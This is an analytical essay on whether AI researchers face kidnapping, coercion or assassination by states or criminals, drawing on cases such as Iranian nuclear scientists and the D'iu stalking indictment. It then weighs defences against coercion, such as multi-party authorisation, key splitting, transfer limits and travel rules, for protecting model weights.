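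Cases involving people in comparable positions, such as nuclear scientists, employees of a defence-software company, cryptocurrency owners and telephone engineers, are better evidence of this risk than theories that someone is systematically killing or abducting American scientists. Those theories have spread far enough to prompt a federal investigation, but Grey Dynamics' *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists* finds that most of the people involved worked in unrelated fields, with different levels of access to secrets, and that the individual cases have likelier explanations.

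### Frazier's argument that AI experts are targets

Shortly after Israel killed a group of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that AI experts had become strategic targets too. His article, *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (2025), rests on five premises:

1. Progress in AI depends on computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent.
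2. A small number of experts supply much of the talent, and they have few substitutes.
3. Governments have attacked scientists before in order to set back a rival's programme.
4. World leaders want to win the competition in AI badly enough to take extreme measures.
5. The United States protects the other four inputs, through export controls, cybersecurity, trade-secret law and the defence of power plants, but has no strategy for protecting the people.

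Few would dispute the first premise. For the second, Frazier relies mainly on what people will pay. Meta reportedly offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised billions of dollars for a new company that had shown the public little more than a sparse website. These sums show that employers and investors think a few people are very valuable. But a bonus measures what one company gains by hiring a researcher away from another, which could be far more than a foreign government would gain by detaining the same researcher. Frazier also cites OpenAI's staff rallying behind Sam Altman after the board dismissed him, but that is evidence of his value as a leader, which nobody can extract by force.

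Frazier's example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is more relevant. About 200 researchers produced its best-known work, and about a quarter of them had spent time at American academic institutions. Frazier suggests that the United States could have delayed the company by stopping those 50 people from going home, though he does not endorse doing so. This might have worked, but only if the 50 included people the other 150 could not replace.

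The fourth premise is the weakest. Frazier infers a willingness to go to "extreme lengths" because the leaders of the United States, China, France and India all want their countries to lead in AI. Governments also want to lead in aircraft and medicines, but they do not usually kill each other's engineers to get ahead. Wanting to be first is a much weaker motive than fearing what a rival will do with its lead, so the premise would look stronger if a government believed that another country's AI was about to leave it defenceless.

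On the fifth, Frazier acknowledges that famous people such as Altman may already have extensive protection. He worries mostly about lesser-known experts and those at poorer companies, which still seems fair.

Even if all five premises are true, they give more reason to fear that scientists will be killed than that they will be kidnapped, because Frazier says little about how a government would get a captured scientist to share what they know.

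### How good is the comparison with nuclear scientists?

Frazier's historical evidence comes from Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists who study attacks on nuclear scientists. He cites them for the claim that more than 100 scientists have been targeted since 1944. Their own Georgia Tech article, *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, gives "nearly 100 instances" between 1944 and 2025. Both figures could be right, because a single instance may involve several people. Jordan's CV on Georgia Tech's website lists the underlying study as work in progress, so outsiders probably cannot yet check how she and Whitlark classified each case.

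Jordan and Whitlark count a scientist as targeted if a state captured, threatened, injured or killed them while trying to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A threatening message therefore counts the same as a murder. Because the definition covers only attempts at prevention, the total is a poor measure of how often states seize scientists to learn from them. Most known examples of such seizures come from the end of the Second World War, when Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists and put them to work.

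The 100 instances span eight decades, an average of a little more than one a year worldwide, but the risk has been very uneven. At least four countries have targeted scientists in nine national programmes, and since 1950 the victims have most often worked for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

Iran has suffered most in recent years, though counts of the dead differ. Jordan and Whitlark report that ten scientists in its nuclear programme died in attacks between 2007 and the Israeli operation of June 2025. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, puts the number at six. For the June operation, Frazier, writing within weeks of it, gave both nine and at least ten, while Jordan and Whitlark give at least 14. Some of the disagreement must be about which suspicious deaths were attacks and which of the dead were nuclear scientists.

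The earlier killings were covert, but in June 2025 Israel openly killed many Iranian scientists at once and said why. It also used social media to threaten a far larger group of Iranian scientists with death, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The threats were coercion on a large scale, but they were meant to make scientists stop working and did not require them to reveal anything.

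Governments have at least considered kidnapping scientists. *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) describes an American plan during the Second World War to kidnap or kill a German atomic scientist. It concludes that states turn to such plots out of desperation, when they believe their existence is threatened and have no military or diplomatic answer. The Israeli operation of 2025 fits this explanation badly, because Israel was already winning and was bombing Iran's nuclear facilities at the same time, so desperation may explain a lone assassin better than a campaign of this kind.

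Frazier concedes two differences between nuclear scientists and AI experts. Nuclear scientists typically work for a state and only on weapons, whereas AI experts mostly work for private companies on products with many uses. Also, nobody doubts what a nuclear weapon can do, while AI's capabilities are still disputed. But working for a private company may offer less protection than it seems to. In 1980 Israeli intelligence allegedly bombed the home of Italian engineer Mario Fiorelli and the firm he worked for, as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq's nuclear project.

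A third difference, which Frazier does not discuss, is who attacked whom. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and most victims worked for states that could not easily strike back. Abducting an American researcher in San Francisco would be a violent crime on the territory of the world's strongest military power, and few governments would risk that for a training method they might get another way. The history is more worrying for an AI expert from a weaker country, or for anyone travelling. Yahia El-Meshad, who led Iraq's nuclear programme, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel room in 1980.

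#### The German specialists of 1946

The clearest case of a state forcing skilled people to work for it is the Soviet removal of German specialists after World War II. In October 1946, Soviet forces put more than 2,000 engineers, scientists and technicians, along with their families, on trains to the Soviet Union. The group included Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on the V-2 rocket. In 1947, some of the rocket engineers helped the Soviets launch V-2s. The Soviet government kept most of the specialists for several years before letting them go home.

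The Soviet Union's forced transfer of German specialists worked up to a point, but under conditions that would be very hard to reproduce. Its army occupied the area where they lived. It took their wives and children too, paid the specialists, and gave them colleagues, workshops and captured hardware. It also had capable engineers of its own who could judge the Germans' advice. But it kept the Germans away from its most secret rocket work, which limited what they could contribute.

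### The case of Igor D'iu

In the closest recent case in the technology industry, prosecutors allege surveillance and stalking but not abduction. KQED's *Russian Spy Stalked Palo Alto Techies for ‘the Motherland,’ Federal Prosecutors Say* reports that US prosecutors filed an indictment in California against Igor D'iu, a Russian national, on 17 November 2026. They accuse him of following and watching employees of a technology and defence company for the Russian government. The indictment does not name the company, but Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026) reports that Reuters and BBC News Russian identified it as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

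D'iu is 25 and comes from Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky, on Russia's Pacific coast. He had told his mother he was working as a security guard. Prosecutors say his handlers recruited him through Telegram and told him he was serving "the Motherland". Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026) reports that he flew from Istanbul to Mexico City in June, and that his handlers connected him with someone who helped him cross the US border.

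#### What prosecutors allege

*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of what he allegedly did next. His handlers sent him "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive. These contained home addresses, career histories, relatives' names and an assessment of each person's strengths and weaknesses. D'iu's tasks included confirming who lived at the addresses and photographing employees' laptop screens in cafés near the office. He also carried equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. For this he received three payments of $15,000 in cash.

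Around 3 September, he allegedly followed a female employee of the company for nearly 30 miles as she drove away from the office. She tried to lose him by turning off unexpectedly and running a red light, but he kept following. She called emergency services, and he gave up when she found a police officer. The police report described her as emotionally distressed.

#### How investigators found him

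Police began investigating after her call and traced the car, which D'iu had rented with a driving licence that led them to him. The company gave them security footage that showed the car outside its office on earlier days. The footage may also show him trying to follow two other employees. D'iu told police he had wanted to ask the woman on a date.

Prosecutors say he then changed his car and telephone number and left California for several weeks on his handlers' orders. By the time he returned, the FBI was investigating him. Accounts in his own name contained searches for the company and for employees' addresses, and agents intercepted forged identity documents sent to him from Kyrgyzstan. In October they searched his home and found about $18,000, profiles of at least three employees and a notebook with ten handwritten addresses, many of them employees' homes. They arrested him on 30 October.

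The remark about a date matters to security teams because, without the company's footage, a police officer might reasonably have treated the incident as one man pestering one woman. An employee who reports a frightening stranger usually does not know whether the stranger is acting on a personal fixation or being paid by someone abroad, and the early signs can be identical.

#### Where the case stands

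D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November and remains in custody, with the next hearing on 17 December, according to court papers seen by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США*, 2026). He is charged with conspiracy, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, interstate stalking and document fraud, which carry a combined maximum of 21 years in prison.

The alleged motive had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with company secrets. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026) quotes US attorney Craig Missakian describing an operation "to target and harass employees" because their company was helping Ukraine. Photographing laptop screens looks more like ordinary espionage, but the court filings do not indicate whether D'iu obtained any company data, and Bloomberg's sources said that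 no confidential information had leaked. A profile of somebody's weaknesses could help a government recruit, blackmail or frighten them. The public allegations do not establish which of these the handlers intended.

If the allegations are true, a state can cheaply find out where a company's employees live. D'iu received $45,000 in total. The FBI calls people like him "disposable agents", and he seems to have been careless. An abduction would need several competent people, somewhere to hold the victim and probably a way out of the country, none of which appears in the charges.

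### Criminals who want money

Criminals kidnap people in the technology world, mainly for cryptocurrency. CertiK (2026), a company that sells security services to cryptocurrency businesses, counted 52 wrench attacks (physical attacks to steal cryptocurrency) worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same period of 2025. It counts only incidents that public sources confirm. The 52 attacks killed one victim and included 20 home invasions, up from one a year earlier, and 16 kidnappings.

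CertiK counted 72 attacks in 2025, up 75% from the year before, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). The same post cites a separate database kept by Jameson Lopp, co-founder of a firm that stores bitcoin for its customers, in which known attacks roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

France accounts for all of the increase in 2026. CertiK recorded 33 attacks there in the first half of the year, up from ten. In all other countries combined, the count fell from 29 to 19, and the United States had only four. French authorities use a broader definition and recorded 77 incidents in those six months, so CertiK's figures are certainly too low for France and probably for other countries. But they show no sign of a wave of such crimes around San Francisco.

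CertiK also reports that the sums involved rose almost twelvefold, to $124 million. That figure includes unpaid ransom demands and money the authorities later recovered, so criminals made much less.

Attackers often threaten a spouse, parent or child, because most people will give up any amount of money to protect them. The same would be true of AI researchers, but their wealth is harder to steal. Much of it is likely to be in company shares, which take time and paperwork to sell, whereas the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can empty it in minutes and no bank can reverse the payment. Researchers who hold a lot of cryptocurrency face the same danger as anyone else who does, and those who have sold their shares may look to a kidnapper like any other rich people.

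Kidnappers face more risk when they have to hold someone, as a case in Malaysia in April 2026 shows. The kidnappers held a South Korean man for four days and demanded ten million USDT, a digital currency that tracks the US dollar. His family paid three million. The authorities froze and recovered 82% of that payment and arrested three suspects. In contrast, attackers in France broke into a couple's home, forced them to transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin, and left as soon as they had it. CertiK knew of no recovery in that case.

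### Engineers who disappeared in Mexico

Mexican drug cartels may have kidnapped people for their skills. In 2011 the Mexican army dismantled a private radio and telephone network that served a cartel across four states. WFSU's *Mexico Busts Drug Cartels' Private Phone Networks* (2011) reports that soldiers seized 167 antennas and more than 150 repeaters. The network stood in territory controlled by the Zetas, a cartel founded by deserters from the Mexican special forces. Designing, building and maintaining it required people with training.

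Over the previous two years, at least 13 telecommunications technicians had vanished in north-eastern Mexico. Two, who worked for the state oil company, were later found dead, and the other 11 were still missing. One group disappeared from a hotel in 2009 while repairing telephone towers. None of the families received a ransom demand, which is very unusual in a kidnapping, and several wives believed that the cartels were forcing their husbands to work. In Motherboard's *Radio Silence*, the wife of another missing specialist also suspected that he had disappeared because of what he knew.

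This is the closest thing to a precedent for what AI companies fear, but the evidence is circumstantial. None of the 13 had come home to say what happened, and a cartel might also kill a technician it suspected of helping the police or a rival gang. The lack of ransom demands and the victims' shared occupation make forced work the most plausible explanation.

If the explanation is right, the Zetas had two advantages that a kidnapper of AI researchers would probably lack. First, they controlled territory where they could hold people for a long time. *‘We Were Simply Animals’* (Turati, Gómez Durán and Budasoff, 2026) describes cartel camps elsewhere in Mexico where kidnapped men grow drugs without pay, often for years, so captivity on this scale is possible where the state is weak or complicit. Second, the Zetas' technology was simple. Scott Stewart, a security analyst and former US State Department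 agent, said that such networks are fairly easy to build from commercial equipment. A gang leader who knows nothing about radio can check whether a prisoner has done the job by listening to a handset.

### Governments that stop experts from leaving

A government can restrict people more easily on its own territory than abroad. Frazier notes that a scientist's own state may be more dangerous to them than that state's enemies, and gives the example of Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist. The Soviet authorities suspected him of conspiring with their opponents and arrested him during a research trip in 1940. He never appeared in public again.

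China's controls on AI experts are far milder, but they are growing. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that since early 2026 China has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg's sources, by late September the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives also needed Beijing's permission to travel abroad, even for short trips.

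New border rules that also took effect that month allow the authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Someone who commits a crime overseas that endangers national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years, starting from the day they return.

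Officials were anxious partly because Meta had bought Manus, an AI start-up, for more than $2 billion. Manus had closed its offices in China, laid off staff and moved to Singapore before the sale. China ordered Meta to undo the deal anyway, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

These measures are meant to keep knowledge in the country, and none of the reports describes officials using a travel ban to make a researcher reveal something. But a person who cannot leave has little power to refuse a meeting with the security services, and neither does someone abroad whose children need permission to join them. Chinese citizens who work at American AI companies have reason to consider this before they visit their parents. They may never have broken a rule on exporting technology, but the Chinese authorities would decide whether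 they had.

A state that wants to question a researcher from a foreign laboratory can detain them at its own border much more easily than it can kidnap them. Detention requires no safe house or smuggling, and officials can describe it as law enforcement. It is possible only if the researcher travels there, so companies are more careful about staff travel to some countries than to others.

### What can force extract?

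Force can produce some things quickly and others hardly at all. The main reasons are how long the attacker has to control the victim and whether the attacker can tell that the victim has really complied. The times below are rough guesses:

| What the attacker wants | Time under pressure | How the attacker knows that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Minutes to days | The money arrives |
| A password | Minutes | It opens the account |
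| Access to a company's systems | Hours to weeks | The right files arrive |
| An explanation | Days to weeks | Another expert tests it |
| Skilled work | Months or years | The project succeeds |

Money is the easiest thing to extract by coercion because it is worth the same whoever holds it. The attacker does not need to understand the victim's job, can see at once whether the payment has gone through, and has no further use for the victim afterwards.

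A **password** is almost as easy to check, but it is worth nothing by itself. The account may require a second proof of identity or hold nothing the attacker wants, and the company can cancel the password as soon as it learns what happened. Unlike a criminal who takes a bitcoin key and so has the bitcoin, somebody who takes a researcher's password still has to get into the company's systems and out again before anyone notices.

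**Access** means making the victim use their own position, for example to copy model weights. A missing employee can't do this, so the victim has to keep coming to work, around colleagues and security staff. The attacker therefore needs a lasting threat, most obviously against a relative, and the victim has a chance every day to ask for help. Where multi-party authorisation is required, coercing one person is not enough.

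An **explanation** of how a laboratory trains its models is even harder to extract, because the attacker cannot easily recognise a good one. A frightened person may lie, say whatever seems likely to end the ordeal, or be honestly wrong. Large teams build modern AI models, so a researcher who understands one part of the process may know little about the rest. Telling a true account from a false one takes experts, and sometimes an expensive training run. The information also goes out of date as the laboratory continues its work after the researcher's capture.

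Even a willing expert may find it hard to transfer what they know. *Scientists as Spies*, an article about American fears of Chinese recruitment programmes, leaves open whether a country can easily use what a visiting scientist has learned elsewhere. It adds that the FBI's cases against participants had failed to show harm to US national security. If a willing expert struggles to transfer tacit knowledge, a prisoner will presumably transfer less of it.

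To get months of skilled work from an AI researcher, a captor would have to provide what an employer does, including expensive chips, data, software and colleagues. The work also involves many small judgements that a guard cannot supervise, so a captive could work slowly or introduce errors that look like bad luck. The Soviet Union got useful work out of captured rocket engineers because it could supply the rest of a research programme, and because cooperating was the engineers' best hope of a decent life. A modern state could probably do the same with experts on its own soil, but this looks close to impossible for a criminal gang.

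### When bribery or hacking is cheaper

Hacking is usually a better option than force for an attacker who wants something from an AI company. A hacker on another continent can steal a password, and try again after a failure, with little danger of arrest. Kidnapping works only once, and everyone learns what has happened. The employer can cancel the victim's access the same day and will search thoroughly for anything else that is missing.

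Insiders can also steal without being threatened. In 2024 US prosecutors accused a Google engineer of taking confidential AI files while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A paid insider can choose what is worth taking, explain it afterwards and stay in place to collect the next version, while someone acting under threat has a strong reason to hand over as little as possible.

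The obvious alternative to kidnapping researchers for explanations or skilled work is to offer them jobs. If Meta could tempt researchers with $100 million, a government that valued their knowledge as highly could make a similar offer, openly or through a company. Ten such offers would cost $1 billion, which a large state that considers AI vital could afford. Unlike captives, the recruits would be enthusiastic about the work and free to call their friends.

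Bribery, recruitment and hacking do not always work. High salaries make researchers harder to bribe. Someone with $50 million may have no interest in another $5 million, but is as afraid for their children as anyone else. Some researchers would refuse to work for a particular government for any amount of money. Hacking also becomes harder as companies improve their computer security, which could lead attackers to target people with legitimate access instead. This already happens to cryptocurrency owners with excellent digital defences, who are robbed in "wrench attacks", where criminals use violence or threats to make them hand over their funds.

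AI researchers therefore face more plausible dangers than being kidnapped for what they know. A criminal might rob or abduct a rich researcher for money. A state might detain one who travels within its reach, or threaten an employee's family to get a few minutes of access. Such a threat would leave no missing person for the police to look for, and the company might learn of it only if the employee felt safe enough to report it. Employees have a strong reason to keep quiet if they expect to lose their job or security clearance for admitting that a foreign government has approached them. Companies can at least change that by promising in advance to help staff who come forward, and by keeping that promise.

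## How much depends on a few people, and can that be reduced?

Leading AI companies probably depend on a few people more for their access and leadership than for secrets that only they know. A company can reduce its dependence on one person's access by requiring several people to act together. Know-how is harder to spread, and some of the rules that protect access make losing the people with that know-how more damaging.

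### What one person can hold

Frazier treats talent as a single ingredient of AI progress, but an expert can matter in several ways.

Access is the ability to make a company's systems do something, such as copy the model weights. An engineer with access may not understand the model especially well, and the company can withdraw the access in seconds.

A thief can take written secrets, such as source code, training recipes and records of failed experiments, without taking the person who wrote them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with industry and government experts, reports that a court has convicted a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI files for China's benefit. Whoever receives such pages no longer needs the engineer, though they may need someone of similar skill to understand them.

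Tacit knowledge stays with the person who has it. A good researcher may sense which of ten promising experiments will fail at a larger scale without being able to explain why. Leadership, which includes the ability to raise money, attract staff and settle arguments, also stays with the person. Killing a leader could destroy that ability, although a kidnapper could not use it elsewhere.

A model's architecture, its structure before training, falls between these kinds of knowledge. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights, points out that the architecture is small enough to leave a company "in the mind of an engineer". The weights of a leading model, by contrast, fill terabytes. Many more people need to know the architecture, from researchers who look for improvements to engineers who make the model run efficiently. That makes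 it hard to keep secret, but it also means that no single engineer is the only source.

### Is anyone irreplaceable?

Meta's reported $100 million signing bonuses are weak evidence that any researcher's knowledge is irreplaceable. The figure came from Sam Altman, who was describing a rival's attempts to recruit his staff. Even if it is right, a small advantage can justify a huge bonus when a company spends enough. If a company plans to spend $10 billion on computing, a researcher who gets 1% more out of that money than the next-best candidate would is worth $100 million more, even though the company could manage perfectly well with that candidate.

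Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 is better evidence, but it shows dependence on a leader. After the board dismissed him, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of them probably thought nobody else could run the company, though they also hoped to sell shares and were angry with the board.

Departures are a more direct test. When Frazier listed America's most important AI experts in 2025, three of them, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Andrej Karpathy, had already left OpenAI. Sutskever and Karpathy were among its founders, and Murati had been its chief technology officer. OpenAI is still one of the leading developers, so it could stay at the front without Sutskever. These departures are weaker evidence about the effects of a sudden death, because the three left at different times and colleagues could still call them.

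Ideas also move between companies, largely because researchers change jobs. Several companies have built models of similar ability with mostly different staff, which would be surprising if one person held the decisive secret. DeepSeek's rapid progress against much richer American companies also suggests that no one person does. A secret can still be valuable for the months before rivals work it out, and a company might have one researcher who regularly makes the next discovery before anyone else.

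AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so losing an exceptional programmer should harm a company less than it did a few years ago. AI's effect on how much a laboratory depends on its senior researchers is less clear. If AI does more of the routine work, each person who decides what to build directs more of it, and a bad replacement could waste more. A growing share of a laboratory's know-how also sits in its models, which someone with the right access can copy. Over time, this should make access to the models more attractive to an attacker than anything a researcher knows.

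### What sudden losses have done to science

It is hard to measure how much a scientist matters to colleagues, because good scientists choose good colleagues, who might have done well anyway. Studying sudden deaths avoids some of this problem. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent American life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly, and found that the collaborators' output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower.

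Azoulay and colleagues started with 10,349 elite scientists, chosen for achievements such as heavy citation, large grants or early prizes. They kept those who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or under and still active in research, and removed 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. The remaining 112 had written papers with 5,267 other medical school faculty members. The researchers matched 96% of these collaborators with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author had not died, and compared how the two groups' publications changed, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

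The fall in the collaborators' output became statistically significant only three or four years after the death, and their output never recovered. Grief or a disrupted project would have reduced output sooner and only temporarily. The closest and most recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than the others, so the difficulty of replacing a team member's skills cannot explain the whole effect. The loss also did not seem to come from the dead scientist's influence over grants. Output fell most among people who worked on closely related topics, which led the researchers to conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

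The average star in the sample had 47 co-authors. If they were equally productive, a 5% to 8% fall in their output would equal the loss of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. That is serious for a research field, but far from a collapse. The field as a whole may lose less. MIT News reported that the researchers thought another group might slowly grow to replace the one that shrank.

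These were university laboratories publishing papers, and most of the collaborations were no longer active when the star died. An AI company's researchers work together every day and depend on one another more, so the immediate disruption could be worse. But a fall that takes three years to appear might come too late to matter in an industry that replaces its best models several times a year.

Losing many scientists at once can do lasting damage to research. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects on German science of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Both hit some departments much harder than others, for reasons mostly unrelated to how well their research was going. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output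 typically varied), and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last.

People therefore mattered about four times as much as facilities, at least in the short run. Losing star scientists did the most harm, so the effect of losing one person would depend on who it was. For an average member of a laboratory of 200, Waldinger's estimate would imply a fall of 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. The comparison with facilities fits AI badly, because an AI researcher can do very little without a data centre, whereas a chemist in 1940 needed a bench and some glassware.

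The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists are the closest parallel to an attack by a hostile state, but there is little good evidence of what they achieved. Frazier writes that eliminating experts can stall a nation's progress, but gives no estimate of the delay. After the killings of 2010 to 2012, Iran kept enriching uranium, and by 2021 it had reached 60% purity, well above its earlier peak of about 20%. Many technicians can run enrichment machines, but fewer people have the skills to design a weapon, so the killings might still have slowed weapon design. Because the Israeli campaign of June 2025 also hit nuclear facilities, it is almost impossible to tell how much of any delay since then came from the deaths. If Waldinger's result holds for Iran, the effects of losing the scientists will last longer than those of losing the buildings, but it is too early to know.

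### Requiring several people to agree

The evidence on lost scientists is about know-how, which takes years to replace. But a company can decide how much access any one person has.

RAND sets out recommendations for five security levels, from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations at level 5. Multi-party authorisation first appears at level 3. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model's weights to a new data centre. She files a request, the system records it, and other authorised people review it and approve or refuse it using their own credentials. RAND recommends that several people approve each such copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and that at least two approve any change to sensitive code. There must be no emergency override that lets one person skip the approvals, because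 an attacker would demand that the person use it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a detailed set of controls for the top level, also requires one of the people approving any operation on the weights to be a designated custodian. It recommends enforcing this rule with either approval software or "split knowledge", in which nobody holds a whole cryptographic key.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key, treated as a number, among several people. To split it among five, someone draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at a height equal to the key, then gives each person one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three people can find where it crosses the axis and recover the key. Two people who combine their points learn nothing about the key, because a different parabola fits those points for every possible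 height.

#### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of five people has a 5% chance of giving in to coercion in a given year. That figure is surely far too high, but it makes the effect easy to see. If the attacker needs only one of them, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the attacker needs three of them to act together, the chance is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.1%.

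More approvals also make honest work harder. The last column of the table assumes that each person is unreachable on 10% of days, because of illness, holidays or travel:

| Approvals needed, out of five people | Chance that an attacker coerces enough people in a year | Chance that too few people are reachable on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
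| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five looks like a good choice. Requiring all five would stop work on 40% of days, and staff would soon demand a way around the rule.

All of this assumes that coercing one person makes the attacker no more likely to coerce another. If two of the five are a couple, and anyone who threatens their household controls both, the attacker needs only one more person, and the risk with three approvals rises from 0.12% to about 0.7%. If three of the five share a house, it rises to 5%, the same as relying on a single person. A shared office or a company retreat has the same effect if one event there could put three approvers under an attacker's control.

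Shared travel also creates a risk of losing the key by accident. At level 5, RAND recommends having no backup method for recovering keys, since an attacker could use it too. If any three of five people can open the system, the company can lose two of them and still get in, but if three die in the same plane crash, it is locked out permanently. The company can reduce this risk by choosing approvers who live apart and not letting more than two of them travel together.

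Even approvers who never meet are not fully independent, because attackers choose their targets. An attacker who has coerced one approver and learned that he needs two more has a reason to go after them, and he can force the first to name them. This is one reason to rotate the duty, which the standard recommends as a defence against collusion. If a company picks two approvers at random each day from a group of ten, any given pair will be on duty together only about one day in 45. An attacker who controlled both would have to keep up the threats for weeks, and either of them could ask for help during that time.

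A rule that requires a second person's approval can fail if that person approves everything without looking. A coerced employee can give a plausible reason for a request, and a busy colleague has little cause to doubt it, particularly now that AI produces far more code than people can read carefully. But a colleague who pays attention may notice something wrong with the person as well as the request. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking secrets, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Most of those employees had not been coerced, and warning signs are easier to find in hindsight, but a terrified colleague might be at least as easy to spot.

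### Delays, limits and travel

A delay prevents an attacker from finishing quickly. At level 4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code people use to access the weights, so that others have time to notice the change and block it. A wrench attack on a cryptocurrency owner can be over in minutes, but an attacker facing this delay would have to control the victim for more than a day, during which the victim's family or employer might raise the alarm. The delay helps much less against a lasting threat to a relative, because the attacker can wait.

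Limits on how much data anyone can take out help more against lasting threats. RAND suggests, as one option, letting approved researchers run any code they like on the weights but limiting each to one gigabyte of output a month. Some leading models already exceed a terabyte, so a single researcher would need more than 80 years to copy one. Compression and partial copies would make theft faster, and RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the real one. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take one researcher about eight years, which is a very long time to keep threatening someone. RAND gives 50 accounts as an example of a suitable limit, and an attacker who controlled all of them could complete the same theft in two months.

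RAND also proposes capping the number of people with each kind of access at 100 for this limited kind, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, and 20 for the ability to copy the weights. Some of the experts it consulted thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

Multi-party authorisation may partly settle this argument. If each person has a 0.1% annual chance of giving in to coercion, and any one of them could copy the weights alone, cutting the group from 100 people to 20 would lower the annual risk from about 10% to 2%. Keeping all 100 but requiring two of them to act together would lower it to about 0.5%, again assuming independence. A smaller group would still cost less to protect, because at level 5 RAND recommends physical protection and counterintelligence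 support for everyone who handles sensitive material. At $80,000 a person, protecting 20 people would cost $1.6 million a year.

The same principle applies to travel. At RAND's top security level, people work with the most sensitive systems in person and under supervision, and can connect remotely only for critical production needs. A border official who detains a researcher abroad cannot force her to use access that works only inside a guarded room at home. A company with looser rules could let a traveller's permissions expire before the trip and renew them when she returns to the office. This fits RAND's level 3 recommendation that nobody have permanent access.

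Devices should be limited in the same way as permissions, so that a traveller carries an almost empty laptop and phone and has little to give up to any government, including her own. RAND mentions news reports of suspicions that the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, had been copied during a trip to China in 2007. It also describes US border officers pressing Sidd Bikkannavar, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to let them search his NASA phone when he came home from Chile.

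These measures protect the weights better than they protect the person. An attacker who doesn't know about the rules, or doesn't believe a victim who explains them, may still hurt her. Companies should therefore say publicly that no employee can release the weights alone or reach them while travelling. For the same reason, banks put up signs saying that staff cannot open the safe. The announcement doesn't need to reveal who the approvers are or how the system works.

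Emergencies are the hardest case for both delays and approvals. In guidance reproduced in the standard, NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to consider the danger of two-person rules when public safety needs an immediate response. A sensible compromise would let any one authorised person shut a system down or cut its connections, but require several to copy weights or loosen controls. An attacker who coerced one person could still cause an expensive interruption, but that is much better than a theft.

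It is unclear how many of these recommendations the leading companies have adopted. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable, and Gekker and colleagues expect reaching it to take more than five years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two publications share authors, some of whom work for a company that sells AI security services. But the basic case for requiring two people to approve a dangerous action is much older than AI and does not depend on these forecasts.

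### Sharing know-how and planning for succession

A company can't split a researcher's judgement into pieces the way it can split a cryptographic key. It can only decide how many people have the know-how, and the right number depends on which threats it is trying to guard against.

If a company's only expert has a 5% chance of being captured by an attacker in a year, the company has a 5% chance of losing the know-how and the attacker has a 5% chance of gaining a source for it. If five people fully share the know-how and each face the same risk, the chance of losing all five is almost zero, again assuming the events are independent, but the chance that the attacker captures at least one rises to 23%. Sharing know-how protects a company against murder, illness and resignation, but makes it somewhat easier for a kidnapper to find someone who can explain it.

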